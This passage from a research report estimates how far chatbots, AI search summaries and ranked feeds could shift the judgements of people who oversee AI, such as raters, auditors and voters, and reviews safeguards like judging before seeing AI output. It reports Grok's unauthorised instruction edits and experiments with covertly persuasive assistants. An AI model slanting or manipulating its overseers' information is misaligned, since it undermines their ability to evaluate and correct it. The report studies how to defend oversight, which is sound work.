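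Seven in ten Americans get news from search engines at least sometimes, and *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that they often do so to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true. A slanted summary could therefore reach overseers when they try to verify something they read in a feed. Google withholds its summaries from some breaking-news searches, so the 77% overstates how many people see AI summaries of the day's events.

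Chatbots are a much smaller source of news. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported that 15% of American adults get news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do and only 1% prefer them to other sources. Across the Digital News Report's markets, 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The report's weekly figures are 6% for the US, 4% for the UK and 14% for South Korea, according to Press Gazette. The US figure is lower than Haner's, probably because "weekly" is a stricter test than "at least sometimes".

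People who oversee AI professionally probably use chatbots for news more than the average person does. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use is also higher than average on the far left (16%) and far right (15%).

In the markets where the Reuters Institute asked about clicking through to original sources, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through from a chatbot. So a little over four in ten chatbot news users regularly click through. The share of all respondents who do so from search engines is higher, at 19%, mostly because so few people use chatbots for news. Chatbot news users are more likely than search users to click through in order to verify what they have read. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate their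 diligence.

### How often users bring up politics

For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in autumn 2026. It found that 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%.

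Those shares rose sharply as people prepared to vote. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). But only 8% of American adults were using any chatbot for election information in mid-October, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026).

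A small share of conversations can still matter. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* recalls that Facebook executives used to defend their platform by noting that only about 6% of what users saw was political. That figure did not settle the argument about the platform's influence. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. AI regulation resembles those contests more than a presidential race, because most voters have no settled view of it and few other sources to draw on. Anthropic's published categories do not separate AI policy from the rest of politics, so how often users ask Claude about it is unknown.

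### Overseers' own use of AI

Figures for the public are a poor guide to people who use AI in their jobs. The best-known estimate for paid online workers is from 2023, when Veniamin Veselovsky and co-authors hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Writing a summary is easier to hand to a model than choosing between two answers, so the figure may not apply to raters. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its choice is submitting the chatbot's judgment instead of their own. Developers do not routinely publish how many of their raters do this, or what those raters read outside work.

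Staff at AI laboratories are probably the overseers most exposed to AI-selected information. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in about 60% of their work. Some told interviewers that they now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, a shift like the one Shi and colleagues found for personal topics. Anthropic's survey covered engineering work in general, not how staff decide whether a model is safe to release.

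Evidence about legislators and ministers is scattered. The US House of Representatives announced in September 2025 that it would offer Microsoft's Copilot assistant to as many as 6,000 staff, but the number of licences does not measure how often aides use it to prepare briefings on AI bills. The ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, is more informative. The magazine New Scientist obtained it through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT's list of reasons included regulatory and ethical concerns. The answer was reasonable, but the minister responsible for AI policy got it from a product made by a company that the policy would affect.

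Officials also use AI to condense what the public tells them. The UK government built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the government reported that the results were nearly identical to those of officials. That is encouraging, but an AI developer has little stake in how cosmetic procedures are regulated. In a consultation on AI regulation, the developer of the underlying model could be one of the respondents, and an official who reads only the list of themes would not notice if the model had merged one theme into another.

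These records establish that AI has entered the work of every group, but not how much of each group's information it selects.

### Which sources chatbots draw on

A chatbot's answer to an overseer about a recent event depends largely on the web pages it retrieves. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) shows that this selection can change abruptly. Reddit, a discussion site, supplied on average 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from 18 July to 7 August 2026, one of the largest shares of any site. Its share began to fall on 8 August, dropped below 1% on 14 August, and averaged 0.52% over the next few days, 86% less than its earlier average. It had also fallen in September 2025, from about 10% to about 2%.

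OpenAI did not explain either change. One theory is that the first fall happened because Google had stopped letting automated tools retrieve 100 search results at once. If so, a technical change at Google altered which sites OpenAI's chatbot cited. Analysts at the marketing firm Semrush doubted that this could explain the whole fall and suggested that OpenAI might also have deliberately rebalanced its sources.

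Losing Reddit as a source could make answers better or worse. The problem for an overseer is that two people asking the same question a week apart could get answers drawn from different material without knowing it. The format can also change. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that, during an audit of election answers, Google's AI switched from written summaries to lists of links in about February 2026, more often for election questions than for others. An audit of slant may therefore be out of date within weeks.

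Chatbots can also keep citing a source after it stops being updated. Klonick and DiResta describe Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. It seems not to have updated any article since 24 April 2026, and more than 13,000 user-suggested corrections are stuck in a queue. But one outside analysis found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. An auditor who avoided Grok to stay independent of xAI could still be reading xAI's encyclopedia through a competitor's product.

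### How well the answers hold up

Chatbots did better than search engines in a test of foreign propaganda described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, one question of the second type asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had actually shelled. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

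The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if its answer never challenged the false story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated it. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while those on Microsoft's Bing mostly did not.

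The search engines passed if they returned one good link, even among several bad ones that a real user might click. This easy standard makes the chatbots' lead more impressive and the summaries' poor showing less serious. The summaries' failures could still mislead more people, because far more people see summaries than get news from chatbots. The test covered only 15 stories, and Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context and links.

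Other audits have reached much harsher conclusions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found fault with the accuracy, balance or sources of 90% of their answers about elections. Nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. The two audits are compatible, because an answer can reject a false story and still get a detail wrong or cite a poor source. NPR's measure is more relevant to an overseer who wants to know whether a dramatic claim is true, while Forum AI's is more relevant to an auditor who will rely on the details.

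Neither audit measured political slant across many subjects, but The Washington Post did. Hindi (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the Post found ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides. Chatbots can also create a slant by declining to answer. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A user who got no answer would not gain a new false belief, but would keep any they already had.

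### Questions in which the developer has a stake

These audits dealt mainly with elections, health and foreign affairs. Chatbots' answers about AI companies, the risks of AI and the rules that would govern it matter more for oversight, because the developer has an interest in those answers.

In February 2025, users found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had hidden instructions to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. Because the instructions affected which sources Grok used, its answers could have left out this criticism even if every sentence was accurate.

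An audit could ask several chatbots to assess several developers, including their own. Suppose chatbot A gives its own developer's safety record 7 out of 10 and a rival's 5, while the rival's chatbot B gives both developers 6. Each chatbot then scores its own developer 1 point higher than the other chatbot does, which suggests that both favour their own developers.

This comparison would miss a slant that all the chatbots share. If two chatbots were both a point too generous to every AI company, or both gave too much weight to the costs of regulation, the gap between them would not change. Detecting a shared slant would take a benchmark from outside the industry, such as assessments by experts who had worked from original documents. Even then, an auditor could not tell whether chatbots that favoured light regulation did so because their developers wanted it or because the web pages they retrieved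 favoured it.

### One owner for the feed and the chatbot

X is a separate case because one company controls both the feed and a chatbot that overseers may have to judge. Descriptions of the feed as "Grok-powered" suggest that the chatbot reads posts and picks the ones it likes. The code that xAI, now SpaceXAI, published in January 2026 describes something different. The ranking model borrows its design from Grok-1, an early Grok model, but its job is to predict what a user will do. It takes the user's history of likes, replies and other actions, and estimates the probability of each possible action on a new post. The system then combines the estimates:

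score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × probability of the action)

Actions such as liking and reposting have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. The candidate posts include some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Making people think well of Grok is not a goal of this design, so any effect on their opinion of it would be a side effect, as in the example of a feed that a company ranks by clicks alone.

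But the owner can change the design by altering the weights, filtering out a subject or adding a term for some other goal, and publishing the code does not prove that the live feed runs on it. In a 2023 trial, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed shifted users' views in a conservative direction, but the feed then ran on an earlier system, and the trial did not establish whether anyone at the company had intended the effect.

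In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims of "white genocide" into unrelated conversations, a clear example of how quickly an AI system's output can change for everyone who uses it. Its owner, Elon Musk, had promoted the same theme. On 15 May, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions early on 14 May, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions, tighten its review of changes and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

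xAI said a single unapproved edit affected conversations across the platform. People noticed within hours, but a change that made the feed show 20% fewer posts about Grok's failures would be much harder to spot.

Other companies also make both chatbots and products that select what people read. Google produces search summaries and Gemini, Microsoft has Bing and Copilot, and Meta runs Facebook and Instagram as well as Meta AI. An overseer judging any of these chatbots may have learned about it through the same company's other products.

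### Why shared slant does not average out

If every overseer relied on a different slanted source, the slants would largely cancel out. They cancel much less when thousands of overseers rely on a few chatbots. Suppose each chatbot's slant typically moves its users' ratings 3 points up or down on a 100-point scale. Let H be the sum of the squares of the chatbots' shares of users, and ρ the correlation between their slants. With many raters, the slant adds this much variance to the average rating:

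variance from slant = 3² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H]

This has the same form as Arbuzov's formula for a panel of judges, with chatbots in place of judges. The typical error is the square root of the variance.

| Where 1,000 raters get their information | Typical error in the average rating |
|---|---|
| 1,000 sources with unrelated slants | 0.1 points |
| Four chatbots with equal shares and unrelated slants | 1.5 points |
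| Four chatbots with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% | 1.9 points |
| The same four, with slants correlated at 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| One chatbot | 3.0 points |

Lower exposure would reduce these errors in proportion. If only 15% of the raters used the four chatbots in the third row and the rest used no slanted sources, the typical error would be about 0.3 points instead of 1.9.

The correlation between slants is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Chatbots from different companies learn from much of the same text, search the same web and sometimes cite the same encyclopedia. Paywalls and blocks on automated access also push them towards the pages that remain open. Researchers interviewed by NPR found that AI tools are more often wrong about subjects with many unreliable sources and few reliable ones, which suggests that their mistakes have common causes. New kinds of AI failure are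 often such subjects, because the developer may be the only party with detailed information when the first reports appear.

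## An estimate of how far overseers' judgements are shifted

The calculation for raters who share a few chatbots used a figure of about 3 points for how far each chatbot's slant moves ratings, and that figure was a guess. Nobody has measured how far AI-selected reading shifts overseers' judgements of AI. But experiments have measured how far feeds, summaries and conversations shift other judgements, and surveys have measured how many people encounter each of these. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate. This estimate is new, most of its inputs come from research on political attitudes, and some are assumptions.

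### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen and colleagues distinguish receiving a message from accepting it, and they also tested how much receiving it matters. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

In one of their survey experiments, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points at first, of which 5 remained a month later. If conversations that began with the advertisement had the same effect, showing it to a whole population would raise support by 0.9% of 5 points, or about 0.04 points.

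Acceptance has probably increased since then. The chatbots in that 2025 research were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. But a more persuasive model has no effect on the 99% of people who ignore the offer.

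An estimate for oversight needs two more factors, because judgements often come some time after the reading and because developers and governments add many people's judgements together:

shift = share exposed × effect when exposed × share that persists × net direction

Net direction is the share of exposed people whom the slant pushes one way, minus the share it pushes the other way. If a set of feeds pushes 75% of raters towards answer B and 25% towards answer A, the net direction is 0.5. In the eight-week trial of a covertly persuasive assistant, shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. This would not happen with a single auditor, because their findings aren't averaged with anyone else's.

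### Counting exposure only once

An intention-to-treat effect is an average that already includes the people whom the treatment never reached. For the covert assistant, the formula can therefore use either the intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues found, unadjusted, or the 0.068 SD effect on people who heard the argument, multiplied by the 51% whom it reached. Multiplying 0.034 SD by 51% would count exposure twice and roughly halve the estimate.

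The estimate still has to allow for people who don't use the product. The trial of X's feed recruited only active users of X, so its effect of 0.12 SD does not apply to anyone else. For an electorate, the effect should be multiplied by the share of voters who use a feed of that kind, but not by the 85% of participants who kept to their assigned feed. Multiplying by the 85% as well would be a small mistake here, because Gauthier and colleagues got very similar results when they estimated the effect on people who complied.

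### From standard deviations to ratings

A developer collects choices, not attitudes. One simple way to convert between them is to assume that raters' inclinations towards B follow a bell curve and that each rater picks B if their inclination is above some threshold. If p is the share who would normally pick B, and their reading moves everyone by d standard deviations towards B, then:

new share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d)

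Φ turns a position on the bell curve into the share of people below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. When raters are evenly split, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so the new share is Φ(d).

| Source of the shift | Size | Change on an evenly split question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the covert assistant | 0.034 SD | 1.4 points |
| Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed | 0.12 SD | 4.8 points |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 14 points |

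The covert assistant's trial provides a check on the model, because Velez and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides on a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert assistant shifted participants by 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7), which fits the model's estimate of 1.4 well. The open conversation shifted them by 21 points (margin of error 17 to 25), so the model's estimate of 14 is too low.

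Much of the gap probably arises because the researchers counted neutral answers as votes against the payment. Most participants began as supporters, and a mild supporter had to move only one step, to neutral, to count as having changed sides. The average shift of 0.49 points on a five-point scale is equivalent to about half the participants moving one step, so it is quite possible that 21 in 100 changed sides by this count. The 21 points also come from one question, while the 0.36 SD combines three.

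The feed trial provides another check. The algorithm moved views on the war in Ukraine by 0.12 SD, and the share of users with a positive view of President Zelensky fell by 7.4 points. The model predicts a fall of 4.6 points from the comparison group's 67%. That prediction is within the trial's margin of error (2 to 13 points), and the effect on this question may be larger than most because Gauthier and colleagues picked it for their main chart. Still, the conversion seems more likely to understate changes in people's answers than to overstate them. For some questions, the true change could be about one and a half times the predicted one.

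### Repeated exposure

Overseers who use a feed or an assistant every day do not receive a single dose. Assume that 40% of any shift survives each month, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found in the British conversation experiments, and that an overseer gets an equal dose every month. The total after the second dose is 1.4 times one dose, after the third it is 1.56 times, and it settles at:

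1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

That is the level immediately after each dose. It falls to 0.67 by the end of the month and averages about 1.09 over the month. Repetition of this kind would therefore most affect raters who work soon after reading, and would make little difference to those who judge at a random time.

Most of a shift seems to fade quickly while a small part lasts much longer, so the assumption that shifts fade at a steady rate is probably wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted people again five to ten months after a conversation about a British policy issue. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, leaving 14%. If the effect had shrunk by 60% every month, only 1% would have been left after five months and almost none after ten.

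The lasting part can accumulate. Suppose the latest monthly dose counts in full, the previous one counts for 40%, and each of the nine before that counts for 14%. The total is about 2.7 times one dose, though the margin of error on the 1.9 points means the multiple could be from 1.7 to 3.7. The estimate assumes that the tenth conversation on a subject is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful because people run out of views to change and models run out of new arguments.

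How much of the shift persists also depends on the question. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 57% of the initial shift in an index of three immigration questions remained after five weeks. For the share of participants who supported one of the policies asked about, only about 38% of the shift remained.

Evidence from everyday use is mixed. Velez and colleagues found that the covert assistant's effect did not grow over eight weeks, but this was a weak test of whether the effect accumulates, because the average participant had only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. On X, people who turn off the algorithm may still see similar content from accounts they found through it.

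The feed's 0.12 SD already includes the effect of seven weeks of repetition, so multiplying it by 1.67 would be wrong. Under the 40% assumption, seven weeks of steady exposure produce about 78% of the eventual effect, which implies a ceiling of roughly 0.15 SD.

### When a shift changes the outcome

A shift of 0.12 SD away from answer B reduces support for B from 52% to 47%, which reverses the result. The same shift reduces 65% support to 60% and 90% to 88%, so B still wins. A shift can reverse a majority only if that majority is smaller than the one the shift would create on an evenly split question. This limit is about 55% for a shift of 0.12 SD and 64% for the shift caused by an openly persuasive conversation.

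Collecting more ratings makes this worse, because it reduces random variation but leaves the shift of 4.8 points unchanged. Chance typically moves the result by about 1.6 points with 1,000 raters and by about 0.5 with 10,000. The table gives the approximate chance that a panel reaches the right verdict when 52% of raters would prefer B without contamination.

| Number of raters | No contamination | Shift of 0.12 SD against B |
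|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 4% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Enlarging a contaminated panel makes it reliably wrong, where a small one would sometimes be right by luck, and the narrow margin of error makes the result look trustworthy.

A shift in raters' judgements can distort a reward model even if the same answer still wins, because the model is trained on the size of the majority as well as on which answer won. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a shift of 0.12 SD changes the gap between two answers' scores by about 0.19, whether raters were evenly split or divided 65 to 35. This change is almost the same size as the gap in the earlier example, where training could amplify a five-point lean to 88%.

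A shift of 0.12 SD changes at most about 5% of labels, well below the 16% that Wu had to reverse to halve even the smaller reward model's score margins. But Wu reversed labels at random, which can't change the winner unless at least half of all labels are reversed. Reversing 5% at random would reduce a 52% majority to 51.8%, while reversing 5% all against the majority would reduce it to 47%.

A shift of 0.12 SD changes twice as many labels on an evenly split question as on one where 90% agree. Wu found that reversed labels do the most harm on close pairs, but nobody has tested close-pair reversals that all go in the same direction, as those from a shared slant would.

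### Scenarios for three kinds of overseer

The scenarios below apply the formula to a question on which people would otherwise be evenly split. For a single auditor, the points in the last column are the change in the probability of an unfavourable finding in a borderline case.

| Overseer | Scenario | Share exposed | Effect | Persists | Net direction | Shift | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
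| Paid rater | Low | 50% | 0.034 SD | 100% | 0.5 | 0.009 SD | 0.3 points |
| Paid rater | Middle | 75% | 0.12 SD | 100% | 0.5 | 0.045 SD | 1.8 points |
| Paid rater | High | 100% | 0.17 SD | 100% | 1 | 0.17 SD | 6.7 points |
| Laboratory auditor | Low | 100% | 0.14 SD | 40% | 0.5 | 0.028 SD | 1.1 points |
| Laboratory auditor | Middle | 100% | 0.25 SD | 40% | 1 | 0.10 SD | 4.0 points |
| Laboratory auditor | High | 100% | 0.36 SD | 100% | 1 | 0.36 SD | 14 points |
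| Electorate | Low | 15% | 0.034 SD | 100% | 0.5 | 0.003 SD | 0.1 points |
| Electorate | Middle | 54% | 0.12 SD | 100% | 0.5 | 0.032 SD | 1.3 points |
| Electorate | High | 54% | 0.15 SD | 100% | 1 | 0.081 SD | 3.2 points |

For paid raters, the low scenario uses the covert assistant's effect, and the middle scenario uses the feed's effect. The high scenario assumes that every rater asks a one-sided assistant about the subject on the day of the rating, as participants did in the experiment on social media and mental health. In all three scenarios, the effects don't fade, because raters keep using these products while they work. The exposure figures are guesses.

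The auditor has to read an AI-written briefing, so exposure is complete. The low scenario uses the effect of an AI's default history summary, though that effect may not be real, and assumes that slants in different parts of the briefing partly cancel out. The middle scenario uses the effect of a one-sided search summary. Both scenarios assume a month passes between reading the briefing and writing the report. In the high scenario, the auditor questions a chatbot that defends the company and decides the same day.

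For the electorate, 15% is the share of Americans who get news from chatbots, and 54% is the international share of people who use social media for news. In the middle scenario, every ranked feed affects its users as much as X's did in 2023, which may overstate the effect, and the feeds partly shift opinion in different directions. In the high scenario, they all shift opinion on AI in the same direction, and their effect has reached its maximum. None of the figures includes feed users' influence on their friends.

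The high estimate for the electorate is about 30 times the low one, so these scenarios are not forecasts, but they help to distinguish the cases. On the middle assumptions, a ranked feed could decide a referendum on AI that was already within about a point of a tie, but it would not change the winner of a lopsided one. An auditor with a slanted briefing is a more serious concern than an electorate, even if the auditor forgets most of the briefing, because the auditor has to read it and one company's interests determine its slant.

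Expert opinion gives a rough cross-check. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect found in a survey experiment would remain in ordinary life, using unskippable video advertisements as the example. The median answer was 14%, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If 14% of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect remained, the shift would be 0.05 SD, or 2 percentage points on an evenly split question. The full range of answers gives shifts of 0.1 to 8.6 points. In the covert assistant's trial, the ratio of the two effects was 9%.

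### Political attitudes as a stand-in for judgements about AI

Every effect in the table concerns a subject other than AI. The only index of attitudes to AI comes from the covert assistant's trial. Its margin of error, from −0.009 to 0.113 SD, is compatible with no effect and with an effect nearly as large as the feed's.

People's views of AI are less settled than their views of politicians, and they could also respond to influences that have no political equivalent. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), participants gave their views on policy proposals, discussed them with a chatbot, and gave their views again. Six of the 12 topics concerned relations between people and AI chatbots. A control group chatted with the chatbot about travel instead, because simply talking to a chatbot might change what people think of chatbots. Unlike a good conversation with a chatbot about tax, a good conversation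 with one about AI regulation is itself evidence about its subject, because it shows what AI can do.

The effect of reading about AI can be tested in the same way. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people's views on AI before and after they read a packet of articles. Some packets described AI systems in human terms and others did not, and one packet warned of severe, large-scale dangers to society. To use this design with the formula, researchers would only need to have participants rate a chatbot's answers after the reading.

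### Whether expertise protects overseers

The scenarios apply results from the general public to auditors, with no reduction for expertise. The evidence on whether experts' judgements shift less is limited and contradictory.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted investment decisions, people with more investment expertise moved less towards the AI's advice, were less likely to reconsider and felt less influenced. Only 88 participants counted as highly expert, and the difference in movement was only just significant (p = 0.034). The experts also had more moral trust in the AI than the others, so people who trust a system more evidently don't always follow its advice more.

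Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found no such protection. Their participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. Some had an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. When nobody told participants which answers were correct, this assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than one that had always been right. Participants who rated their expertise in the subject more highly were no better at resisting. Those who said they enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted best.

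Self-rated expertise is a poor measure of actual expertise, especially here, because many of these participants were psychology students and the researchers had chosen questions that most people find difficult. Professional auditors should do better in areas they know, but those who audit new AI systems often work outside those areas and, like these participants, may never learn whether a particular judgement was right.

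Knowing more about an issue seems to reduce AI's advantage over human persuaders without removing it. In the contests between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat people by 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they do not show how far AI moved knowledgeable listeners in total. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

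If professional knowledge halved susceptibility, which is a larger reduction than any of these results implies, the auditor's middle estimate would fall from 4 points to 2 and still be larger than the electorate's.

### Judgements that do not follow from attitudes

Ratings and audit findings are actions rather than attitudes. In experiments with real petitions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI raised support for a petition by 0.15 SD. Under the threshold model, a shift of that size would add at most 6 signatures per 100 people, but the share who signed rose by 19.7 percentage points. The AI asked people to sign, and no feed or briefing includes such a request for an audit finding, but the result shows that small changes in attitude can accompany large changes in behaviour.

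The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but it gained signatures mostly from people who already had. By analogy, a slanted briefing might have little effect on an auditor with no concerns about a company, yet persuade one who already suspects a fault not to report it. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss that effect.

Salience is the hardest part to convert. The closest measure is from the feed trial, where users who switched to the algorithm moved 4.7 points (0.11 SD) towards Republicans' policy priorities. If an auditor's chance of testing for a fault changed by the same 4.7 points, and the test found the fault 90% of the time, the chance of finding it would change by about 4 points. But there is no good reason to expect the same figure, because ranking crime above healthcare in a survey is a different task from thinking of a way a chatbot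 might fail.

The threshold model doesn't help here, because in it everyone has some inclination on the question and reading shifts that inclination. An auditor who has never heard of a new type of failure has no inclination about it.

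## Tests of ways to protect overseers' judgement

Under the middle assumptions, a slanted briefing shifts an auditor's judgement more than a ranked feed shifts a voter's. Safeguards for people who have to read what an AI writes are therefore especially valuable. Researchers have tested several, mostly in medicine and in online experiments, but they have tested very little that would help with the ambient channel, the overseer's general reading.

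### Recording a judgement first

An overseer can write down an answer before seeing the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and co-authors tested this procedure and two milder ones. One hid the AI's suggestion until the participant asked for it, and the other hid it for 30 seconds. They call all three "cognitive forcing functions" because each interrupts the habit of accepting a suggestion without thinking. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

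| How participants worked | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% |

The forcing functions cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 64% to 48% without reducing overall accuracy. But people who never saw a suggestion did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong, which are the cases an overseer is there to catch. The three procedures gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't establish that judging first works better than a short wait. Participants also found the forcing functions more complex to use.

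Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, varied only whether people judged a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. Their 150 participants read witness statements and judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty, with help from a fictitious AI that was wrong in the last of three cases. In that case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the assessment. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group had seen the assessment and could respond to it, when only 43% gave the right verdict. Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong verdict, but nearly half chose a "medium" probability of guilt.

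A developer who used this procedure should keep each rater's first answer, because the final one has lost much of its independence. But when the AI is right, first answers are less accurate than answers given after seeing its assessment. In the two cases the AI assessed correctly, 35% of those who judged first were right both times, compared with 63% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

Professional knowledge doesn't stop an AI's answer from influencing people's judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue samples and then saw an AI's. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, whether or not this improved their estimates. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients'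 risk of violence.

Checking the AI's answer afterwards may not help either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's choice, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Their confidence in GPT-4's choice rose after the research, even when that choice was wrong. Many took their failure to find contrary evidence as support for it. Everyone gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's choice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without that step.

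The order made less difference in a trial with 70 American doctors. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found that doctors scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the AI's analysis before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers also found signs that the AI's supposedly independent analysis followed the doctor's when the doctor's came first. An auditor who includes their own findings when asking an AI for a second opinion may likewise get an answer that follows those findings.

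### Fixing the criteria in advance

Recording an answer before talking to an AI gives overseers little protection if the AI can tailor its arguments to them. In the investment experiment in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, 59% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Participants noticed that the tailored arguments had influenced them more, but they didn't rate the AI that used them as more trustworthy or more often correct.

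An overseer could instead commit to criteria and their weights before any personalised advice begins. None of these experiments tested this. Committing early should help against priming, because a week of accident stories could not then change how much safety counts in a chatbot's overall score.

Criteria that a rater writes down after the week of stories would preserve the effect of those stories. Fixed criteria, like Bob's initial preferences, also fail to account for a real danger that the stories reveal.

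### Warnings

Orchinik and Rand, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice with 3,208 Americans who were about to talk to a persuasive chatbot. The notice said that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. People who read it changed their attitudes 48% less than people who didn't (margin of error 37% to 59%). Also telling them which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

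That figure may overstate the warning's effect. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so this would be a cut of about a quarter. Both estimates of the reduction are imprecise, and they probably differ because the two methods weight the experiments differently.

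Warnings are easy to add, and this one did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show whether the warning would also make people ignore a chatbot that gave them sound, balanced evidence.

A warning's wording affects how well it works. Vicente and Matute told some participants that an AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The first group followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias, although both groups had the same information. A general warning about AI errors also helped. But in a further experiment, people who had the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who had no AI help.

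Designers can also change what the AI gives the overseer. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to call the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI attached a descriptive flag instead of recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. An audit tool could similarly mark passages for attention without giving a verdict, although its choice of passages would still affect what the auditor noticed.

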